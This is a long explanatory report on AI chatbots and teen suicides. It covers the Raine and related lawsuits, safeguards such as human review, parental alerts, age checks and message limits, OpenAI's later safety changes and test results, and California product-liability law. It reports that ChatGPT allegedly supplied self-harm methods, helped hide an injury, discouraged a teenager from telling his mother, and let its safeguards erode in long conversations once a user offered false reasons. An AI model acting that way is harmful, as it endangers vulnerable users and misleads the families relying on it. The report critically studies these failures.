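OpenAI probably had a safer model available before Amaurie Lacey died. When asked for instructions in OpenAI's harder self-harm tests, o4-mini gave unsafe replies over 60% less often than GPT-4o. OpenAI released o4-mini on 16 April 2025, nearly seven weeks before his death. Switching models might have reduced unsafe replies to him by a similar margin if his conversations resembled the tests. Adam died five days before the release.

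In Adam's case, OpenAI could at least have changed GPT-4o's instructions once the flags had built up, for example by telling it to ignore new reasons for a dangerous question he had already asked. This would have taken little effort, but there is no published evidence on how well it would have worked for self-harm. Instructions at the start of a chat may lose influence as it grows longer, so the app would need to repeat them close to the latest message.

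A stricter model would also receive the earlier model's concessions, which might lead it to give similar replies. The company could instead send it only a short summary of the risk and the latest messages. A sudden change of tone might also feel like a rejection to a user who has grown attached, so the new model should at least acknowledge what they have confided.

### Human reviewers

Human review of suicide risk was known practice well before ChatGPT. Facebook announced in 2017 that software would flag posts suggesting suicidal intent to reviewers, who could contact emergency services. In China, researchers used a model to find microbloggers who had expressed suicidal thoughts, according to *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)* (2019). They sent each person a direct message with encouragement, referrals to hospitals and hotlines, and an offer of one-to-one counselling. Twelve trained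 counsellors answered those who replied.

OpenAI already had human reviewers for threats to other people. Sending them self-harm cases too would have required more staff and different training, but little new technology. The number of reviewers in the table might make a company hesitate, though 4,500 is not absurd for a product with 800 million users. The company could also start with teenagers' conversations, which are only part of the total.

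*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* gives a rare measurement of how quickly people can respond. On an online peer support service, software identified users who might be suicidal and human moderators checked. The moderators shared crisis resources an average of about four minutes (245 seconds) after their last assessment question, but the standard deviation was 557 seconds, so some users waited much longer. The researchers say the delay was mostly because moderators kept talking to users to confirm the risk and calm the situation before referring them. They didn't track how those users felt afterwards, so the study shows that quick human review is feasible, but not that it prevents suicide.

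The main objection to human review is privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbots have no equivalent of HIPAA, the American law that protects medical records, and that users don't know how long companies keep what they disclose. Privacy was also OpenAI's reason for not involving the police in self-harm cases. Police visits can also be dangerous, especially for minorities who face more violence from officers. But a reviewer can read a flagged conversation and offer the user a counsellor without involving the police, so the privacy argument is much weaker against this kind of review.

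Some bereaved parents want companies to go further. Laura Reiley, whose 29-year-old daughter used a ChatGPT-based therapy prompt named Harry before she died by suicide, asked in a New York Times essay whether chatbots should have to report conversations about self-harm (Axios, *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide*, 2025). Therapists must sometimes break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger. A similar duty for chatbots would bring help to some people, but others would stop disclosing self-harm. Nobody has measured how large either group would be.

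### Telling a parent or a chosen contact

A parent can do things that a hotline can't, such as staying with the child, making the home safer or taking them to a hospital that night. The parents of Adam, Sewell and Juliana say they learned only after the deaths what their children had told a chatbot. Sewell's and Juliana's parents had already looked for professional help, so they were willing to act but lacked the most important information.

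Some American schools were already using software such as Gaggle, which scans pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm and alerts staff. Parental control apps send similar warnings to parents. It isn't known how much either has reduced suicide. A chatbot company would need a way to reach the parent, usually a linked account, and a rule about what to disclose. It could tell the parent that their child may be at risk without sharing any of the conversation.

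False alarms matter much more when warnings go to parents. If a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users were teenagers with a linked parent, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 800,000 mistaken warnings a week, and a 0.1% rate about 80,000. A trained person should therefore read the conversation before anyone contacts the family, as OpenAI later arranged.

Home is the source of danger for some teenagers. A parent who reads that their child is in distress could respond with violence or punishment. A gay teenager could be outed. In its letter, the Jed Foundation says that where home is unsafe, a chatbot should help the young person tell another adult, and that alerts in schools should lead to counsellors rather than discipline. Saltz and Leibowicz add that companies haven't settled whether a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old should get the same privacy.

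Letting users choose a contact in advance avoids much of this, because a teenager with an abusive father can name an aunt or a teacher. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring the idea. But someone has to set it up before the crisis, and the most isolated users are the least likely to do so. Adam allegedly called ChatGPT his only friend. If a user has no contact, a reviewer could ask whom they trust and connect them to a crisis counsellor if they name nobody.

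### Checking ages

Age checks would have done little by themselves. ChatGPT's memory allegedly recorded that Adam was 16, and Mathias's family says ChatGPT had his age too. Sewell and Juliana were old enough to use Character.AI under its rules. Age checks help only if the company then treats minors differently, such as by withholding more content or linking a parent's account. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had historically specified one ideal behaviour for all users, and had later begun adding protections when it knew someone was under 18.

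An age check would matter more if the product excluded minors. The Jed Foundation wants no "emotionally responsive" chatbots for anyone under 18. That rule would have kept both Sewell and Juliana off Character.AI if the company had enforced it. The foundation also says a birthday typed in by the user isn't good enough.

Chatbot companies could check ages more strictly, as British gambling sites already do by verifying customers' ages against identity records. But requiring identity documents would mean collecting sensitive data about every adult user, and people without documents would lose access. Estimating age from a user's writing avoids these problems but is less accurate, and a wrong guess can leave a teenager with the adult version.

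### Limiting time

Microsoft's 2023 limit on Bing chats shows that a chatbot company could cap conversations almost overnight. TikTok set a default limit of an hour a day for under-18s the same year, but they could enter a passcode to continue. By March, Adam's sessions often ran past 2 a.m., according to the *First Amended Complaint*. The Jed Foundation recommends that chatbots reset or pause late at night and in high-risk conversations, and that safeguards tighten as a user becomes more vulnerable.

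A message limit would reduce a user's total exposure to unsafe replies in proportion to the messages it prevented. Capping Adam at 100 messages a day instead of about 325 would have cut the replies he received by roughly 70%, and the unsafe ones by about as much if the chance per reply stayed the same. A limit would do less to stop safeguards from weakening during a conversation, because the steepest decline in Salmani and Lewis's tests came within the first six replies, and any practical limit would allow far more than that. A reset would remove the chatbot's earlier concessions from the context window, but it would also remove the user's disclosures, unless the company kept a record of the flags.

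A limit would do little in some cases. Mathias's father describes only a few conversations over three months. Sewell found ways around his parents' screen-time rules, and a determined teenager could open a second account or use another chatbot.

A cap can also do harm if it takes effect during a crisis. John Torous, a psychiatrist, told Crisis Now that a chatbot should still respond to a mental health emergency after a user has reached the message limit. An app could stop answering messages about homework and games at 2 a.m. but still connect a user who writes about suicide to a crisis counsellor.

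## Did the changes made after the lawsuits work?

The changes partly worked. OpenAI's tests indicate that by October 2025 ChatGPT gave suicidal users fewer harmful replies than GPT-4o had, and outside testers in 2026 found that it generally withheld information about self-harm methods. The safeguards meant to bring in another person did worse; testers posing as teenagers in crisis rarely triggered an alert to a parent. No published figures show whether any of the changes has prevented a death.

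### What changed, and when

| Date | Company | Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Added a pop-up with the 988 lifeline | No fixed crisis message |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Announced a separate model for teenagers | Same replies for adults and minors |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Introduced parental controls and alerts | Parents who don't know |
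| By October 2025 | OpenAI | Rerouted sensitive chats to safer models | Weak replies from older models |
| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI | Retrained the default model | Poor replies to users in distress |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Minors' attachment to characters |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Began predicting users' ages | Teenagers on adult accounts |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | An older, more agreeable model |
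| May 2026 | OpenAI | Announced safety summaries | Warning signs lost between chats |
| 2026, after April | OpenAI | Let adults name a trusted contact | Adults with nobody alerted |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Launched ChatGPT for Teens | Protections that families had to set up |

To use OpenAI's parental controls, a parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI notifies the parent (eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*). Parents can't read the chats. If software and trained reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent by email, text or push notification (OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). An OpenAI executive said that full-time employees review everything the software flags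 before alerting a parent, and that the company aims to send the alert within an hour of the message (The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*).

OpenAI's trusted contact feature was for adults only when it was announced, which left out teenagers whose homes are unsafe. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, warns that setting up the feature may be difficult for someone already in crisis.

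ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings rather than a new model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. If ChatGPT had followed these rules in March 2025, it would not have presented itself to Adam Raine as the one who saw him.

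Character.AI went furthest by banning minors from open-ended chat instead of trying to make it safer for them, but the ban did nothing for adults. In 2026 tests by Liao and colleagues, companion apps including Character.AI still rarely referred users to help, though the results may not count a pop-up shown outside the chat.

### How safety summaries work

Safety summaries are OpenAI's most direct attempt to keep ChatGPT from losing track of warning signs. When a chat contains signs of serious risk, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about them. If the user later says something that raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT's model receives the note along with the new message. OpenAI trained this model to use the notes, for example to withhold details it would otherwise have given.

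Safety summaries address one possible cause of the erosion of safeguards, the loss of earlier disclosures. With a summary, the model can receive a harmless-looking question on Thursday together with a disclosure from a separate chat on Tuesday. A summary could in principle also help within one very long chat, after the disclosure has dropped out of the context window.

They don't directly address the other mechanisms. A model that has become affectionate, or has already given way twice in the same chat, still has those replies in its input. On Adam's last night, ChatGPT itself allegedly stated his intention, so a note that he was at risk would have added little.

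The notes are also imperfect. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and OpenAI doesn't say who gave the scores. An inaccurate note could make the chatbot treat a novelist as someone at risk for as long as OpenAI keeps the note, which the company describes only as a limited time. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and without them, so the notes seem to do most people little harm.

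### The October 2025 results

OpenAI estimated from real traffic that, after it retrained its model, replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its policy 65% less often. It also reported that clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer poor ones than from GPT-4o, including 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide (630 replies). OpenAI then tested long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability".

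Like OpenAI's August figure for GPT-5, the first two results lack a starting rate. OpenAI published some of the missing rates on the same day as the new results, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), but only for two versions of GPT-5. Its later card for GPT-5.1 gave different scores for the same two versions. The table shows the share of replies in OpenAI's hard self-harm tests that language models graded as avoiding unsafe content.

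| Test | Published in | GPT-5, 15 August | GPT-5, 3 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses intent | October addendum | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| User expresses intent | GPT-5.1 card | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| User asks for instructions | October addendum | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| User asks for instructions | GPT-5.1 card | 85.8% | 94.3% |

Both documents show the same 8.5-point improvement on requests for instructions, but the second shows no improvement on expressions of intent. OpenAI may have changed the tests in between, which it warns can happen. The safest conclusion is that the retrained model was better at withholding information, but it is uncertain whether it was better at responding to someone who says they want to die.

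GPT-4o scored 73.5% on requests for instructions in August 2025, and the October model scored 89.0% or 94.3%, so unsafe replies fell by between 58% and 78%. The comparison is rough because the tests may have changed, but it fits the clinicians' finding that the new model was clearly better than GPT-4o.

The results also call for caution because OpenAI wrote the tests, chose the cases and recruited the clinicians. The clinicians disagreed with one another about 23% to 29% of the time over whether a reply was acceptable, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they knew which model had written each one. OpenAI also built many of its hard tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong. A new model will usually score higher than the old ones on such cases even if it is no better overall, so some of the gain could come from how the cases were chosen.

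The 95% figure is OpenAI's closest response to its own admission about long conversations. OpenAI also said that the new model's safety held up better as conversations grew longer. But it doesn't say how long the conversations were, or whether 95% refers to replies or whole conversations. If it refers to replies, a user who made 20 such requests would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one bad answer, assuming the replies were independent. The test cases were unusually hard, so the rate of bad answers would be lower for ordinary users.

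### Later models and the May 2026 results

The improvement wasn't steady. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests in which a simulated user talks with the model at length and adapts to its replies. In these tests, 84.5% of GPT-5.1 Instant's replies kept to the self-harm policy, compared with 92.0% for GPT-5.2 Instant and 91.1% for GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.3 was worse than its predecessor on self-harm in both the old and new tests, but released it, citing trials with real users in which it had seen no increase in bad replies on self-harm. That is a reasonable argument, but OpenAI didn't publish the trial figures.

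These are the most relevant of OpenAI's published tests because they follow a whole conversation and count every reply. But if 8.9% of replies break the policy, each independently, a conversation with ten replies has about a 61% chance of containing at least one violation. The simulated users were adversarial, so a real teenager would probably fare better. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement in the larger GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's mental health and self-harm measures.

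In May 2026 OpenAI reported that its work on context, including safety summaries, had improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. The improvement was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, apparently in tests that ran across several conversations. OpenAI designed both tests itself to resemble high-risk situations in which the danger becomes clear only gradually.

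OpenAI again published no starting rates, but the numbers allow a guess. If an improvement of 50% means that the share of safe responses rose by half, the share was at most two-thirds beforehand, because it can't exceed 100%. By the same reasoning, the starting rate behind the 39% improvement was at most 72%. ChatGPT would then have missed the intended reply in at least a quarter to a third of these test cases, well after OpenAI had announced 95% reliability in long conversations. If OpenAI instead meant that failures fell by half, the starting rate could have been anything.

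Both claims can be true. The long conversations of October 2025 included some in which users asked for instructions, while those of May 2026 tested whether the model connected a later request with an earlier warning. A model could do well on the first kind and poorly on the second, which is closer to what the families describe.

### What outside testers found

Common Sense Media assessed ChatGPT in October 2025, soon after the parental controls launched. It found that ChatGPT had become better at detecting mental health crises, but said that AI "becomes less safe during extended conversations". A month later, Common Sense Media (2025) reported with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab that ChatGPT and three rivals had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but still missed other conditions that affect young people.

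The most detailed outside test is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after, and concluded that no one under 18 should use the product. The organisation has interests on both sides. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute that ran the tests, and Common Sense Media sponsored a new California chatbot law named after Adam Raine.

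The finding that drew most attention was that no parent's account received an alert, although every test conversation included explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Testers had opened more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages, linked each to a parent's account, and played one of four teenagers in crisis in conversations lasting between five minutes and an hour.

OpenAI objected that the testers hadn't waited long enough, because a new link between accounts takes about three hours to become active. Common Sense Media checked and found that it had linked some accounts less than three hours before testing and others earlier. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, told NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts past the three-hour mark still produced no alerts. He didn't say how many, which matters because no alerts from four accounts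 would be compatible with a system that sends them about half the time, while none from eight would be compatible with one that sends them about 30% of the time.

OpenAI's objection also shows a weakness in the product. The company disclosed the three-hour delay on its help page only after reading a draft of the assessment. Before then, a parent who linked the accounts because they were frightened that evening would not have known that the alerts weren't working yet.

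Testers did get four alerts in their longer tests, which ran for weeks. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and two came after the launch, both within an hour. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is, but the evidence is thin for such a specific claim. The accounts that produced alerts were paid, while those that produced none in the dedicated test were all free, so history wasn't the only difference. One of the later alerts also came on 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, which fits poorly with the idea that an account needs weeks of history.

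Still, four alerts is a poor result for two accounts on which testers sent several hundred messages that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis response. A parent doesn't need an alert for every message, but does need the first one quickly. Common Sense Media reports that some mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. ChatGPT has far more users and would raise more false alarms, but these apps show that a fast warning is possible.

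Psychiatrists also picked out 201 prompts that called for a referral, and testers recorded what ChatGPT offered in reply.

| The reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A hotline, professional or other medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| A crisis hotline (suicide and self-harm prompts only) | 88% | 77% |

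The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The drops in hotline referrals are larger, but ChatGPT for Teens may not have caused them, since OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. A hotline also isn't always the best response, and ChatGPT offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that needed none. But leaving a hotline out of about one in four replies about suicide and self-harm is hard to defend when the number is so easy to add. A fixed crisis message would have supplied it in those replies without retraining.

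OpenAI also seems to have removed useful questions along with harmful ones. The Raines' lawyers complained that ChatGPT's questions kept Adam writing. Before the launch, nearly all its replies to these prompts contained a question, and afterwards only 13% did. ChatGPT asked fewer questions about whether the teenager was safe at that moment, but it still offered to continue the conversation.

The testers found that ChatGPT had improved. Reviewers considered much of its crisis advice clinically sound, and it generally declined to give self-harm methods or help hide an injury, both of which it allegedly did in Adam's case. But the tests used prepared prompts and short role-plays, so they couldn't reproduce months of growing attachment.

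Break reminders rarely appeared in testing. Across nearly 2,000 prompts, the testers saw two, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats, a pattern closer to Adam's. OpenAI says teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but the reminders are meant for the few who spend hours.

Age prediction also failed when testers behaved like young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. After about 1,000 prompts in seven days, some of them stating an age of 13, the system had not moved any of the accounts to the teen version. Adults pretending to be 13 may not produce all the signals the system uses. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had improved the system, so this result may be out of date.

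The Habib family's complaint concerns conversations from January to April 2026, after the October retraining but before OpenAI announced safety summaries. The 30 March reply that allegedly presented suicide as a kind of freedom almost certainly didn't come from GPT-4o, because OpenAI had removed that model from ChatGPT the month before. If the allegation is accurate, a newer model could still give about the worst possible reply to a direct question. One conversation can't show how often that happened, but it does show why even a good average score is weak reassurance for a product with a billion weekly users.

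### What the speed of repair shows

The companies made some changes almost immediately. Character.AI announced its crisis pop-up a day after Megan Garcia sued. LAist reported OpenAI's plans for linked accounts, rerouting and alerts about a week after the company's August 2025 statement, and OpenAI introduced the parental controls in September. It released the retrained model on 3 October, 38 days after the Raines sued. Both companies used classifiers, reviewers, account settings and training methods that already existed.

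The scores from that retraining support the same conclusion. On a new test of replies to users with signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, the score of OpenAI's model rose from 27.3% to 92.6% in seven weeks. On a new test of emotional reliance, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. Later models kept most of these gains, so they weren't just luck. OpenAI most likely improved this quickly after first measuring the problems because it hadn't tried hard to fix them before.

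The speed of a repair is an imperfect guide to its difficulty. A company can release a repair soon after a lawsuit because it began the work long before. OpenAI announced break reminders before the Raines sued, and says its later work on context built on years of research. Other repairs can be slow because nobody gave them priority. GPT-4o stayed available to some users for about six months after GPT-5 replaced it as the default. Removing a model takes no research, although some users were attached to GPT-4o.

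Other parts of the problem look hard. OpenAI had trained its models on suicide and self-harm since early 2023, but their scores in that area rose much less than their scores on the new tests, then slipped with GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI introduced safety summaries more than eight months after saying it was researching how to respond when a user mentions suicide in one chat and then opens another. When it announced them, it called recognising risk that emerges over time a "difficult, long-term challenge".

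That description is fair when a model must notice a pattern in scattered remarks without treating every sad teenager as an emergency, but it doesn't fit a user who states a plan outright, as Adam and Juliana allegedly did. Showing a fixed message or having a trained person read the chat didn't require solving the harder problem of spotting a pattern.

Some of the improvement came from newer models. OpenAI couldn't have put GPT-5 into ChatGPT in 2024, but from April 2025 it could have rerouted sensitive chats to o4-mini.

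OpenAI has since gone further on violence than on suicide. In October 2026 it said that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that it might suspend an account after several such conversations, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI va limita accesul adolescenților la informații despre arme pe ChatGPT*, a Romanian report that relies on Reuters. It also plans to tell parents when it suspends a teenager's account for this reason. This means the company can count worrying conversations and act on the total.

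## How have courts and lawmakers judged the failure?

No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's maker is legally responsible for a user's suicide. Judges have ruled on preliminary questions, such as whether a lawsuit can go ahead and in which court. The Character.AI cases settled before trial, and the Raines' case against OpenAI was still one of 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco at the start of December 2026. Lawmakers have moved faster, but the first state laws mostly require companies to have a crisis response, without making them show that it still works late in a long conversation.

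### What makes a design defective in California

The Raines' lawyers make four product claims in the *First Amended Complaint*, alleging defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful, whereas a negligence claim requires the family to show that the company was careless.

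California has had two tests for a defective design since a 1978 case, *Barker v. Lull Engineering*. Under the first, a design is defective if it makes a product less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, reports that the Raines rely on this test. A user who gets a hotline number from a chatbot would presumably not expect it to help them hurt themselves days later.

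OpenAI could object that most people have no settled idea of how a language model behaves after hundreds of messages. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases where everyday experience is enough to judge a product's safety. The objection would be good if the family's case depended on failure rates or context windows, but it is weaker against the claim that a chatbot should never help a 16-year-old end his life, because people can understand that claim without technical knowledge.

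Under the second test, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits. It considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. This is very close to asking whether OpenAI faced an unsolved problem or made a preventable mistake. Feasibility depends on what was possible at the time. A fixed crisis message and human review would count as feasible, since other companies already used them, but a technique published in 2026 would not.

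The burden of proof under this legal test is unusual because once the family shows that the design was a cause of the harm, OpenAI has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. No published test shows how GPT-4o's replies to a suicidal user changed over a long conversation. That lack of evidence could hurt OpenAI, which has the model and the logs and could have run such a test, whereas in most lawsuits it would hurt the family.

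A failure-to-warn claim depends more on what the company knew or should have known. Under strict liability, the family must show that the risk was known or that the best scientific knowledge available at the time would have revealed it. Under negligence, they must show that a reasonable company would have known of the risk and warned users. Courts usually judge a carmaker's knowledge at the date of sale, but OpenAI supplies ChatGPT again with every reply, so the family's lawyers can argue that anything OpenAI learned up to Adam's last night counts.

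### One admission, two uses

Both sides can use OpenAI's statement of August 2025 that parts of its safety training may degrade in long exchanges.

| Claim | How the statement helps the family | How it helps OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design, consumer expectations | OpenAI had not told ordinary users that protections could weaken | It says safeguards work more reliably in the short exchanges that are common |
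| Defective design, risks and benefits | The company itself identified a specific weakness | It presents the weakness as a technical limit that OpenAI was working on |
| Failure to warn | "Learned over time" suggests OpenAI knew before it spoke | It gives no date, so OpenAI may have learned after Adam died |
| Negligence | OpenAI kept the product on sale with the weakness | It shows a company that looked for faults and disclosed one |

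The most important missing fact is when OpenAI learned that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. If its records show that it knew by the end of 2024, the failure-to-warn claims become much stronger, because Adam's parents could have been warned while he was still using ChatGPT for homework. If it found the weakness in July 2025, the family would need to show that it should have found it sooner.

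Mathias Habib's family is in a different position because he died almost eight months after the statement. OpenAI can say that the risk was public by then. But OpenAI disclosed it in a blog post, and a jury could reasonably doubt that a schoolboy in Lebanon or his parents would have read it.

The Raines may also be able to use the changes OpenAI made after they sued as evidence. California doesn't allow a plaintiff to use later repairs to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. The state's Supreme Court decided in 1974, in *Ault v. International Harvester*, that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims. A jury hearing such a claim could therefore treat the fact that OpenAI retrained its model within 38 days of the lawsuit as evidence that a safer design had been feasible.

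### A product or a service?

Strict liability covers products, but OpenAI called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The negligence claims would survive if a court accepted this argument, so the article overstates its effect in calling it "dispositive". But the families would lose the more favourable burden of proof and the use of later repairs as evidence. Treating ChatGPT as a product would also bring in a body of law that some consider "highly punitive", with punitive damages in some cases, according to the lecture slides in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

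Courts have had to decide whether a book's contents count as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court, applying California law, heard the case of two people who became seriously ill after relying on a published guide to wild mushrooms. It ruled that the publisher wasn't strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them more like a compass.

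If the families complain only about what ChatGPT said, its harmful replies resemble the mushroom guide. They have a better argument when they complain about how the app works, for example that it has no fixed crisis message or that its safeguards weaken as a chat grows longer, because neither of those is an idea that OpenAI was expressing. The claim that safeguards weaken in long conversations therefore suits product liability law quite well, though the evidence that they weakened in these particular chats is thin.

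The National Law Review also says it is unsettled whether design-defect law can apply to language models at all. The law is hard to apply to a model's trained behaviour, since no engineer writes its replies, but much easier to apply to memory, classifiers and human review, which OpenAI's employees set up themselves.

### The Garcia order of May 2025

The only well-known ruling on these questions in a chatbot death case came in May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando, Florida, let most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character Technologies and Google go ahead. She dismissed a claim that Character Technologies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She ruled before either side had gathered evidence, taking Garcia's allegations as true.

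Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, and not from ideas or expressions within it. The court in the mushroom case drew the same distinction. Some of Garcia's most disturbing allegations fit awkwardly within her product claims because they concern the characters' words.

The judge agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company hadn't adequately explained why a language model's words should count. She left open the possibility that the company could raise the argument again with better evidence.

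The order has been influential, but its legal force is modest. It came from a federal trial judge in Florida applying that state's product liability law, and it doesn't bind a state judge in San Francisco. The Florida judge also didn't decide whether Character.AI was defective, whether a safer version was feasible, or why Sewell Setzer died.

Those questions will now go unanswered in his case, because in January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google told the courts that they had agreed to settle with Garcia, Juliana Peralta's family in Colorado, and families in New York and Texas. The parties didn't disclose the terms. A settlement isn't an admission of fault, and companies settle for many reasons, such as legal costs and bad publicity. The families gave up the chance of a trial at which the company's engineers would have had to explain why the app had no crisis message until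 October 2024.

### OpenAI's defences in Raine

OpenAI's answer to the Raines, filed in November 2025, relies on several defences, and some are much stronger than others.

OpenAI's weakest defense is probably misuse. The company wrote that any harm resulted at least in part from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to an NBC News report reprinted by Hindustan Times. In California, misuse is a complete defense to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to respond to people who mention self-harm and had written rules for doing so, so it can hardly claim it didn't foresee such conversations. It may still persuade a jury that Adam was partly responsible because he gave false reasons for his questions, which would reduce the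 damages.

OpenAI also relies on its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. California law lets minors cancel most contracts, and its courts have long refused to let manufacturers use contract terms to escape strict liability to injured consumers. It is also odd to hold the ban on self-harm against a suicidal teenager, because the safeguards are supposed to protect him.

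OpenAI's strongest defence is that ChatGPT didn't cause Adam's death. Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, for which others weren't legally responsible, though they have made exceptions. To establish causation in California, the Raines must prove that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in his death, meaning that it contributed more than trivially. A jury could find that there were several such factors.

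What the lawyers have to prove also depends on how they define the defect. If they allege that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations, they have to show that the weakening led to the replies at issue. That would be hard to prove for the early replies, because ChatGPT was allegedly giving Adam dangerous information by January 2025, before his heaviest use. If they allege more broadly that the chatbot gave harmful replies to a child whose conversations with it suggested he was suicidal, they can use the early replies as evidence. This is probably one reason they call OpenAI's explanation about long conversations a distraction.

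OpenAI's fourth defence is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The law covers information "provided by another information content provider". ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model, although users prompt them and others wrote the training text. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing in a case about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect AI-generated text, but this was not a ruling. The National Law Review considers it "highly unlikely" that a Section 230 defence will succeed.

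A related question is whether a chatbot's maker has any duty to prevent a suicide. California imposes such duties on some professionals, but in 1988 its Supreme Court held in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI has begun to make a similar argument in lawsuits over a Canadian shooting. In November 2026 it told a federal court in California that it shouldn't be held to the standard of psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

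If a court agreed, the families would find it harder to argue that OpenAI had to alert a parent. The ruling would affect their design claims less, because a maker's duty not to sell a defective product applies whether or not it acts as a therapist. *Nally* is also an imperfect comparison because the family in that case mainly complained that the pastors did too little, while the Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son dangerous information and talked him out of seeking his mother's help.

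### Where the case stands in December 2026

In November 2025, less than three months after the Raines sued, the plaintiffs in seven other cases asked for a single judge to handle all the suits, and OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which had sued over a killing in Connecticut. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request and put twelve cases together, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026).

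The order stopped all twelve cases until a judge could take over the combined proceeding. In the meantime, neither side could file motions about evidence or challenge the other's legal claims. Murphy cancelled a hearing on OpenAI's own request for a pause because the order made it unnecessary. He didn't record why the Raines objected, but theirs was the oldest suit, and they had the most to lose from a delay.

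The families who wanted coordination argued that the cases involved the same product and the same expected defences, and would require "terabytes" of data. Their lawyers blamed design features such as persistent memory, sycophancy and an "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". They also listed California's criminal laws on assisting a suicide and involuntary manslaughter among their legal authorities, though the cases are civil.

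Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over the 33 cases. His decisions on shared questions would affect all of them, but each family would still have to prove what happened in its own case. The San Francisco Focal reported on 1 December that whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published the same day, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No trial date for the Raines appears to be public.

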